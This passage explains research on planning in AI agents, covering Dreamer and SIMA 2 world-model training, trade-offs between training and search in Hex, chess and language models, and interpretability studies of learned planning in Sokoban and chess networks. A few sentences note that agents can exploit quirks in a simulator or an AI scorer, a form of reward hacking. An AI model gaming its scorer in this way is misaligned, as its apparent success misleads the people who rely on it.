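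The list also limits what the agent can have tested in imagination. It practised mining iron ore, but the researchers had already worked out that it needed the ore. The world model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, too little to keep track of a whole 20-minute expedition. A human playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a small wall, compared with five in the best earlier model. Inventory items sometimes changed for no reason, and Hafner and colleagues call the model "far from a full clone of the game".

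### Practice in generated worlds

Dreamer 4's world model imitates one game. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates new 3D scenes from a written description or a picture, and lets a user move through them with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 is a separate network that replaces the game.

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team describes an agent that practised in such scenes. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of the company's Gemini model that the team trained further on 3D games. One Gemini model proposed tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and another scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on these scored attempts. The team used urban scenes for practice and natural ones for testing. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom.

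The agent had therefore learned something that carried over from shops and streets to forests. But Genie 3 generated both kinds of scene and Gemini scored both, so the scores could also have risen if the agent had learned to exploit a quirk of Genie's physics or Gemini's scoring. The team also used this kind of training in ASKA, an ordinary commercial game that was new to the agent. There the agent built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 had not managed. This shows that training on Gemini's scores can lead to real progress. But the agent practiced in the game itself, so the result doesn't show that skills learned in a generated world would transfer outside it.

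In these experiments, Gemini supplied the tasks and rewards, and Genie 3 generated the environment. When the environment is text, a language model can generate that as well. The agent types a command, and the language model writes what a terminal or web page would return. This lets the agent delete a simulated database without harming anyone, but an inaccurate simulator can also teach it bad habits. If the simulator writes "order confirmed" even when half the form is empty, the agent learns to leave forms half empty, and nobody notices until it uses a real shop.

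### What still runs when the agent acts?

When DreamerV3 plays, it samples each action from the actor "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues write. The encoder and the recurrent network still run, because the actor needs the code *z* and the summary *h*, which represent the agent's present situation. The networks that predict the next code and the reward separated good actions from bad ones during training, but DreamerV3 doesn't use them or the critic to choose actions during play.

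A good summary of the present can help an agent act well. Ha and Schmidhuber also built a car-racing agent, whose controller averaged 632 points when it received only the compressed current frame and 906, enough to solve the task, when it also received the memory network's summary. The summary contains information about what is likely to come next, so the car could prepare for a bend without simulating any alternatives. They compare this to a baseball player who swings by reflex at a ball too fast to think about.

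Such a forecast isn't an internal trial, because the program computes the summary before the controller chooses an action. The summary is the same whether the car is about to brake or accelerate, so it can't show that one of them would end in the grass. The car's controller only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, so it can't compare the outcomes of different actions internally. Dreamer's actor is a deeper network that wasn't built to make such a comparison, though its design alone doesn't rule one out.

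### Does it matter when the trial takes place?

On one view, a Dreamer agent acts on a reflex that its developers trained in simulation. Its training looks more like Skinner's kind of learning than Popper's, because the actor takes an action in the dream and becomes less likely to repeat it if the imagined result is bad, rather than rejecting the action before taking it. Simulation changes only where the actor makes its mistakes. The finished agent then resembles the third robot at the ramp, whose table already had an entry for wet mornings.

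The opposing view is that a test run during training still counts as a test, even if the agent doesn't repeat it when it acts. A scientist who refuted a theory last year doesn't have to refute it again to keep rejecting it. Dennett's simulator-trained pilots are Popperian even if they later reach for the right lever without thinking. Dreamer's training contains all four parts of an internal trial: the actor proposes an action, the model predicts an outcome that depends on it, the return evaluates that outcome, and the later choice depends on the evaluation. If the model had predicted safe crossings during training, the finished policy would drive up the wet ramp.

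This second view needs a limit, or almost anything would count. A reasonable one is that the agent itself must keep the result of the test. Dreamer meets this limit because the imagined falls change the policy that later acts. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a Dreamer-style world model that predicts whether an already trained agent would fail from a given starting configuration, so that testers can search for failures without running the real environment. This doesn't meet the limit, because the testers run the simulation and the agent learns nothing from it. If it didn't matter who did the testing, even Block's conversation machine would count as having tested its replies, because its programmers tested them.

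The second view seems right if the question is whether the agent made its mistakes harmlessly, and the timing of the imagination is then irrelevant. The timing matters when the agent meets something it never practised. For example, the delivery robot might find a piano on the ramp. Its world model may represent heavy objects well enough to predict a collision, but if the actor never practised with obstacles there, it may drive on. A planner with the same model would use it to predict the collision and stop. However, planning while acting has a weakness, because an error in the model can lead directly to a bad action, whereas developers can test a finished policy before they release it.

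An experimenter could distinguish a planner from DreamerV3 by altering the world model after training. If she changed the part that predicts what comes next so that it forecast a fall in the corridor, the planner would avoid the corridor, but DreamerV3 would still take it because it doesn't use that forecast to choose actions.

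## How far can thinking time replace training?

DreamerV3 simulates possible futures only during training, while MuZero can also search through them before each action. A developer with limited computing power can therefore use it to train a program for longer or to let the program think for longer before each action. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace a given amount of the other.

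### Training against search in Hex

Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Bigger boards make the game harder. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells, varying the size of the network and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots and ran about 700 million matches between them. He used the results to calculate Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. As the reference point, he set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, to zero.

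During training, every model searched 64 positions before each move. Jones then varied the search from 1 position to 512 for models trained on the 9 by 9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen, down to the minimum of one position, where the model played directly from its network.

Suppose a program reaches a certain rating by searching 450 positions per move. With ten times the training and a network of the same size, it would need to search about 30 positions to reach the same rating. With a hundred times the training, it would need about 2, which leaves almost no search for further training to replace.

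Whether longer training or longer search uses less total compute depends on how many moves the program will play. If the original training used as much compute as searching a billion positions, ten times as much training uses the equivalent of another nine billion and saves 420 positions per move. The extra training therefore reduces total compute only after about 21 million moves. Longer search uses far less compute for a single tournament, but longer training uses far less for a program that millions of people play against.

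Jones was surprised that search and training could replace each other so easily, because he had thought search took much less compute. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up. This is why, in the example, searching 420 extra positions on one move can make up for nine billion positions in training.

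The exchange rate between training and search depends on how well the program plays. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. A weak program given a tenth of the training compute needed about 40 times as much search to play equally well, while a strong program given a fortieth of the training compute needed only about 13 times as much. Near perfect play, the trade disappeared because a bigger network alone could not reach that level, and the last improvements required more search.

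### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, went to the other extreme and trained a chess program that never searches. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move, producing 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters, or adjustable weights. To choose a move, the program predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest.

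Researchers call this amortised planning because the computation used for Stockfish's search is spread over many later uses. Training has stored the results of that search in the network's weights. MuZero's prior also stores search results, but they come from MuZero's own search. The transformer can't simply be recalling positions, because almost every new game soon reaches one that was not in its training data. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training set. AlphaZero solved 95.6% with search.

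The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, over 174 games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level, but the program had some help. Its input shows only the current position, so a separate check flagged moves that would bring about a draw by repetition. When its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, Stockfish confirmed this and chose among them. The rated player therefore used some search, though the help came mostly in games it was already winning.

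Against other programs, the model's rating was only 2299. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, which gives the model more chances to err. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. In a separate tournament, they compared the model with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The versions without search score the position after each legal move and choose the best move.

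| Program | Tournament rating without search | Tournament rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used to make the training data | – | 2711 |

These programs differ in their training and inputs, so comparisons between rows are rough. Within a row, search adds more than 400 points even to a strong network. The transformer is about 400 points behind the engine it learned from, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

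Every forced win in the training data has a value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or five, so the network's values don't distinguish fast wins from slow ones. The network also keeps no record of its plan from the previous move. In a winning position, it may start one forced win, switch to another on the next move, and keep delaying the win until it makes a mistake. A program that searches can find the whole winning sequence and follow it.

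Ruoss and colleagues also trained a smaller version that scored positions instead of moves. For each legal move, a program applied the rules to produce the next position, which the network then scored. This is a one-step look-ahead with a perfect model. With the same amount of training data, it played no better than the version that scored moves directly. Seeing the immediate result of a move gave almost no advantage here, so the benefit of search must come from looking further ahead.

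Like Block's conversation machine, the transformer uses the results of tests it did not run, but it also evaluates positions that Stockfish never did.

### Three ways for a language model to use more time

Language models can also trade training for thinking time. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to use the extra time and warn against treating them as one quantity of compute.

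A model can use extra thinking time to write one longer chain of thought. This is the simplest method, but if the chain starts from a misunderstanding, the model has to detect and correct it within the same text. The model can also write many complete answers independently and have a vote or a checker pick one, so an early mistake spoils only one attempt. Finally, a program can search over partial solutions by scoring several unfinished attempts, continuing the promising ones and dropping the rest. This method is the closest of the three to MuZero's tree search. It can discard a good attempt if the early score is wrong. Many systems combine these methods.

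The benefit of many attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. But the user needs one answer, so the system has to find the right one. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also some wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the answers that pass.

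| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance of picking a right answer if 1% of wrong ones pass | Chance of picking a right answer if 10% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 27% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 84% | 34% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 84% | 34% |

With the worse checker, 100 attempts contain on average 5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones that pass. A thousand attempts contain ten times as many of each, so the extra 900 don't improve the odds of picking a right answer. With a checker that gives scores, more attempts can even lower accuracy, because the system becomes more likely to pick a wrong answer that the checker overrates. Hariri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew.

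Voting among attempts requires no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 5% of attempts are right and 30% make the same mistake, adding attempts makes that mistake more likely to win.

An average success rate can also overstate how much repeated attempts help. If a model is right 10% of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half, its average is 5%. A hundred attempts will almost certainly include a right answer to each question in the first half and none in the second, so the success rate stops at 50%, rather than the 99.4% expected if every question had a 5% chance. Villalobos and Atkinson reported something similar for Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, where even the chance of at least one right answer levelled off. With AlphaCode, a DeepMind program for coding contests, that chance kept rising, but the gains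 levelled off when the program had to choose ten attempts to submit.

### Measured exchange rates

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that using 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 on most language tasks. Where a computer could check answers with little compute, as with code or formal proofs, they thought that using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute per answer might cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They had low confidence in the second estimate because it extended a curve to about twice the range of their data.

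Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) later compared the methods directly in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generating more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models. The questions came from a high-school mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. No method was best in every case, but with plenty of compute, a majority vote over many attempts was the best general choice. When compute was scarce, they recommended that five of the models start many attempts and use the first to finish. For the other three, they recommended generating one ordinary answer.

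Beam search, which keeps the few partial solutions that the model considers most probable, did badly in the study. Widening the beam either made no difference or lowered accuracy. On the 2024 competition, Qwen3-235B solved 33.3% of the problems with beam search and 83.3% with a vote, using about the same number of tokens. However, beam search scores a partial solution by how likely the model is to write it, not by whether it leads to a right answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about searches that use a good estimate of where each partial solution leads.

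Longer chains of thought were often less accurate as well. On hard questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its shorter attempts and 48% of its longer ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its shorter attempts and 45% of its longer ones. On easy questions, all eight models were more accurate in their shorter attempts. Agarwal and colleagues compared only questions for which a model had written both short and long attempts, but a model may still write more because it is stuck, so cutting a long attempt short might not have made it right.

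A developer who knows that a model will make many attempts can also train it differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out how in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and making *k* attempts takes about 2*Nk* operations for each token of output. A smaller model can therefore train on more text and make more attempts with the same total computation, though each attempt is weaker.

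Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 small models and then compared the best choices at fixed budgets. On a set of simple arithmetic reasoning problems, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 57.9% of the time, while the best model trained in the usual proportions, with 901 million parameters, succeeded 18.4% of the time. By the formulas above, the budget allowed about 115 billion training tokens and 27 attempts at each problem for the small model, compared with about 5 billion tokens and one attempt for the large one. The small model did better on all eight tasks, and it kept its advantage on the three tasks where they trained the models further.

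All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. The 27 answers counted as a success if any one of them was right, which assumes a perfect checker. With a poor checker, the large model's single answer might be more useful.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared public test results for larger models. The post came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though it doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views. The team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers could get around such a limit if thinking time could fully replace training.

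Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is close to Jones's 15 for Hex, probably by coincidence. Larger models use more compute per token, so the compute used to answer the questions presumably differed by less than the token counts. The models also came from different developers at different times, and outsiders can only estimate the training compute of many of them.

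In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, more tokens stopped helping at some point, but the number of tokens at which this happened varied. On most of the tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off or fell. Still, in most periods the model that used the most tokens did not have the highest score. At the same number of tokens, models with more training scored higher. These results cover only single runs, so they don't show where repeated attempts with a good checker would stop helping.

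How much training a model can replace by thinking longer also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one had about nine times as much training compute. With the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of conversations in which the model uses tools. A small model can make up for some missing training by thinking longer, but it may gain less from the extra time on harder tasks.

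Thinking time can also produce training data. A developer can let a model work on problems for a long time, keep its best solutions, and train the next model to produce them more directly. This is amortised planning for language models, and it could let a model go beyond what its own thinking time would achieve. Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious challenge to limits on training compute, but the evidence is indirect. Developers increasingly train small models that are cheap to run, which would make it easier to produce many such solutions.

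### Does a gain from extra time mean that a model tests its options?

In the thinking-time test, a gain from extra computation doesn't prove that an agent compares options. A language model multiplying 347 by 28, for example, may write down 6,940 and 2,776 and add them to get 9,716. Without room to write, it might get the answer wrong. The extra text helps because it holds the intermediate results, even though the model never considers an alternative.

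When a model makes repeated attempts at a problem, the testing happens outside the network. The model writes each answer without seeing the others and gets no feedback on which ones failed. If a checker predicts whether each answer would work and the system returns one that passes, the system as a whole runs an internal trial. A checker that runs the model's code on real test cases produces an actual outcome instead of a prediction, which is closer to trial and error in a place where errors do no harm. A majority vote doesn't predict consequences, because it only counts how often each answer came up.

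Researchers can't run the thinking-time test on the chess transformer, because it does the same amount of computation for each move it scores. Ruoss and colleagues instead varied the number of layers, which run in sequence, while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, and 32 layers brought no further gain. More layers might let a network work through a line of moves step by step, but they might also just help it recognise more complicated patterns. To tell these apart, researchers have to look inside a network, as they have done with Leela's.

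## Can a network learn to search without being built to?

MuZero compares moves using a search procedure that engineers wrote. A network without such a procedure could in principle learn to search during training, because searching earns more reward. To find out whether any network has, researchers have examined what networks compute between receiving a position and choosing a move. The most detailed results come from Sokoban and chess.

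### A puzzle with moves that nobody can undo

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. If the corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved. A player can avoid this by working out where a push leads before making it, but one who learns only from results finds out too late.

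A program generates the standard levels, which have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. Researchers train agents on about 900,000 levels and test the agents on new ones, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing solutions.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on these levels. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square itself and its eight neighbours. It runs through all three layers three times before each action, and researchers call each run a tick. The memory carries over from one action to the next. The network has no built-in procedure for simulating or comparing moves, and it isn't trained to predict the next board.

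After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels at the easiest of three difficulty settings. An agent that uses a built-in world model to simulate moves before acting solved 84%. Guez and colleagues gave DRC more time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

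"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" takes a behaviourist approach, counting an agent as planning if it handles new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time. DRC meets that standard, but its improvement with extra time doesn't show what the network does while the agent stands still.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC and looked for a plan in its memory. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

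- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later in the game, so the current board doesn't show it directly.

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square, yet it predicted both concepts far better than a similar probe given the board itself. A larger probe that also received input from the neighbouring squares did hardly any better. A probe with 160 adjustable weights and input from one square can't compute a route across the warehouse, which largely answers the worry that a probe may work out the future by itself.

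When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In the first ticks of a level there were only fragments, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. Programmers use the same method, called bidirectional search, to reduce the number of sequences they have to consider. If every step offers three choices, a ten-step search from one end has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches have 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

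In some levels the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one around the obstacle. In others the network reassigned a box to a different target. The initial plans look like options the network rejected, but these levels are selected examples. The researchers also measured the plans in 1,000 games in which they held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks. The plan decoded from the network's memory matched the agent's later behaviour more closely over those ticks.

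### Writing a different plan into the memory

A plan in the agent's memory might not influence its moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally takes the short route.

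Training a probe yields a pattern of 32 numbers for each value, such as "left" or "never". Adding the pattern to a square's memory makes the probe more likely to read that value there. The researchers added "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random patterns of similar size.

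| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied a lot, and some often rerouted the agent, but the gap is still wide in most rows. The researchers specified only the start of the long route and could see in the decoded plan that the network filled in the rest, so they probably hadn't just found delayed motor commands. But each level offered only one alternative, so a network that could no longer use the short route had little choice but to take the long one.

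In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on another DRC, which they had trained for longer. They intervened at many points in difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. When they wrote in a new direction for a box, the agent followed it in 49% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the agent's own direction worked far less often, in 7% and 21% of cases respectively.

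The network tended not to follow the researchers' new direction if the push would have trapped the box. After they stopped intervening, it usually dropped the bad plan they had given it and found a better one. An agent that only carried out stored instructions would not be expected to do either.

### Walking in circles to gain time

DRC agents sometimes walk in a small circle at the start of a level and return to the same square without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduces the reward they are trained to maximize. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that the agent does it to get more ticks of computation before a push it can't undo.

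They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps. On hard levels, they used the F1 score, which balances missed moves against false alarms, to compare the decoded plan at the start of a cycle with plans at the same point in other games. The score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% in the other games, so the agent tended to pace when its plan was poor. During cycles the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 points otherwise.

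When the researchers gave the agent time in another way, by holding it still for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. They also held it still just before it would have paced, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves for the next 30 steps as it had made after pacing. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking. These agents replaced much of their pacing with waiting, and the total time they spent pacing and waiting stayed about the same.

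Extra time mostly prevented hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only after standing still for six steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't pause. Pacing is good evidence that the network uses its computation to improve a plan before it acts, but it doesn't show how the plan gets better.

### How the network extends a plan and takes it back

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan without using probes. Each of DRC's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. Each number belongs to a channel that covers the whole board, so the network has 96 channels in total. Many of them stand for a single direction. If a channel for pushing a box down is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box down from there. The researchers found 59 channels that hold such information and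 call them path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

To check these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels picked at random lowered it by 41.3%.

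The network changes these channels with kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how a number at one square affects its neighbours at the next update. Some kernels extend a path straight ahead, and weaker ones extend it around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along the path and weaken it. Where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

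Suppose a box stands on square A. A corridor leads right from A through B to C, a dead end. From B, a side passage leads down through D to the target. The agent can stand to the left of A and above B. If it pushes the box to C, it loses the level.

This simplified example uses invented numbers; the real network uses many channels and works from both ends. Pushing right from A has a strength of 1. A straight extension passes on 0.8 of the strength, and a turn passes on 0.4. Each square keeps only the strongest direction. When the plan reaches a push into a wall, that push gets −1, and 0.8 of that is added to the push before it.

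| Tick | Right from A | Right from B | Down from B | Right from C | Down from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.32 |

At tick 2, going straight scores 0.8 and turning scores 0.4, so the plan heads for the dead end. At tick 3 it hits the wall. At tick 4 the wall's influence reaches B, where the score for going straight falls to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Turning now scores higher, and at tick 5 the plan continues down to the target without the box having gone near C.

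The network picks an action after every three ticks, so it has to act while the plan still leads to the dead end. This does no harm here because both routes begin by pushing the box from A to B. If the routes began with different pushes, pacing for one step would give the network three more ticks, which could be enough to avoid the dead end.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw the real network do this on a level of 20 by 20 squares. A path growing backwards from the target went straight at a fork, turned, and ran into a wall. The negative numbers then spread back to the fork, and the path took the other branch. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network kept its first path and planned to push the box through the wall.

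Using 512 levels, they repeated this intervention wherever a planned push had suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative number. Making the negative number positive kept the push in the plan in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative numbers in those channels have other uses, such as selecting between competing directions.

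The explanation also led to a repair. On a 40-by-40-square level, the original network failed because its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers made the weights that update and maintain the memory somewhat larger, the paths reached further and the network solved the level.

### Does this amount to search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as producing several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't do this, partly because they found no place where the network stores a value for each plan. The network also didn't need more thinking steps on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, examined more positions.

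The 2025 work weakens the first reason. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the path channels at once, until the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Taufeeque and colleagues now liken a path's strength to a value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it.

However, this strength doesn't measure how much reward a path would earn. In another experiment, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. The researchers wrote both routes into the memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because its signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the researchers left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter. It tends to take whichever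 route connects first. This is normally the shorter one, because paths grow a few squares at a time. The network therefore gets short routes without comparing lengths.

Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one interprets "evaluating". As evidence of an internal trial, the result comes closer to meeting the rejection test than anything found in rats or MuZero's networks. The network represents a path, detects that the path runs into a wall, lowers its strength and replaces it. Changing the entry at the wall changes the strength of the path leading there, and other interventions show that the agent's pushes follow the path channels. The forecast is crude, but the wet-ramp robot's forecast of "fall, expensive repair" was no more detailed. The evidence is strongest for paths blocked by a wall. The network's skill at not trapping boxes may come partly from learned rules of thumb,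 which the researchers mention among the uses of the short-term channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other DRC networks, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes makes the plan worse.

It is less clear how far the result extends. DRC has only about 1.3 million weights, and its memory is laid out like the board, so the network can build a path square by square. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

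### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's network is larger, with 109 million weights, and was not built for research on planning. It is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The full program uses the network to guide a tree search, but the network can also choose a move on its own. It learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the program, whereas DRC learned only from rewards.

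Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves in the network's activity. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White starts by sacrificing a knight on the square g6, which makes sense only because, after a pawn captures it, White's rook can go to h4 and give checkmate.

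Their main method was activation patching, which has three steps:

1. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and note how much probability it gives the winning move.
2. They change a detail of the position, for example by removing a piece, so that the move no longer works. They run the network on this altered position and save its activity.
3. They run the original puzzle again, but overwrite the activity for one square in one layer with the activity saved from the altered position.

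If the winning move loses much of its probability, the overwritten activity carried information that the network needed. The researchers chose alterations that changed the strong network's answer but barely affected the weak network's, because an alteration that interfered only with simple rules of thumb would presumably change both answers.

In the middle layers, the square where the third move ends mattered far more than almost any other. Overwriting it in layer 10 reduced the winning move's probability by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the next most important square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

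Jenner and colleagues also found a component, called an attention head, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the winning move's chances from the equivalent of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero instead had a much smaller effect. A probe given the square where the first move ended predicted where the third would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

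These results show that the network uses information tied to a later move when it chooses the current one. They are weaker evidence that it works through the moves in order, because a network that had learned to recognise the whole pattern of knight sacrifice and rook mate would also need information from h4. The puzzles are also a special selection. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether it compares lines.

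### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied whether the same network looks further ahead. He found that the squares of the fifth and seventh moves also affected the choice of the first, though a probe decoded the seventh poorly. He counts both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth.

The effects depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head that carries information back from the third move mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and less in other puzzles. The squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves, although probes could detect them. This is odd if the network is searching, because the opponent's best reply decides whether a move works. The reply may be obvious in most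 of these puzzles, or the network may handle it in a way that patching doesn't detect.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares in one line often led the network to choose the other, which he takes as evidence that it considers several lines. The result suggests that both lines were present in some form, but a network with two competing habits would also switch if one were weakened. To show that the network compares the lines, a researcher would have to change the predicted end of one and see whether the network's preference changed accordingly.

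### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. They used the logit lens, which feeds a layer's activity straight into the part of the network that outputs the move. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them.

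The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square still mattered, and a probe could still read the third move. The researchers had also kept only puzzles in which the network gave each remaining winning move a probability above 50% once it reached the later positions.

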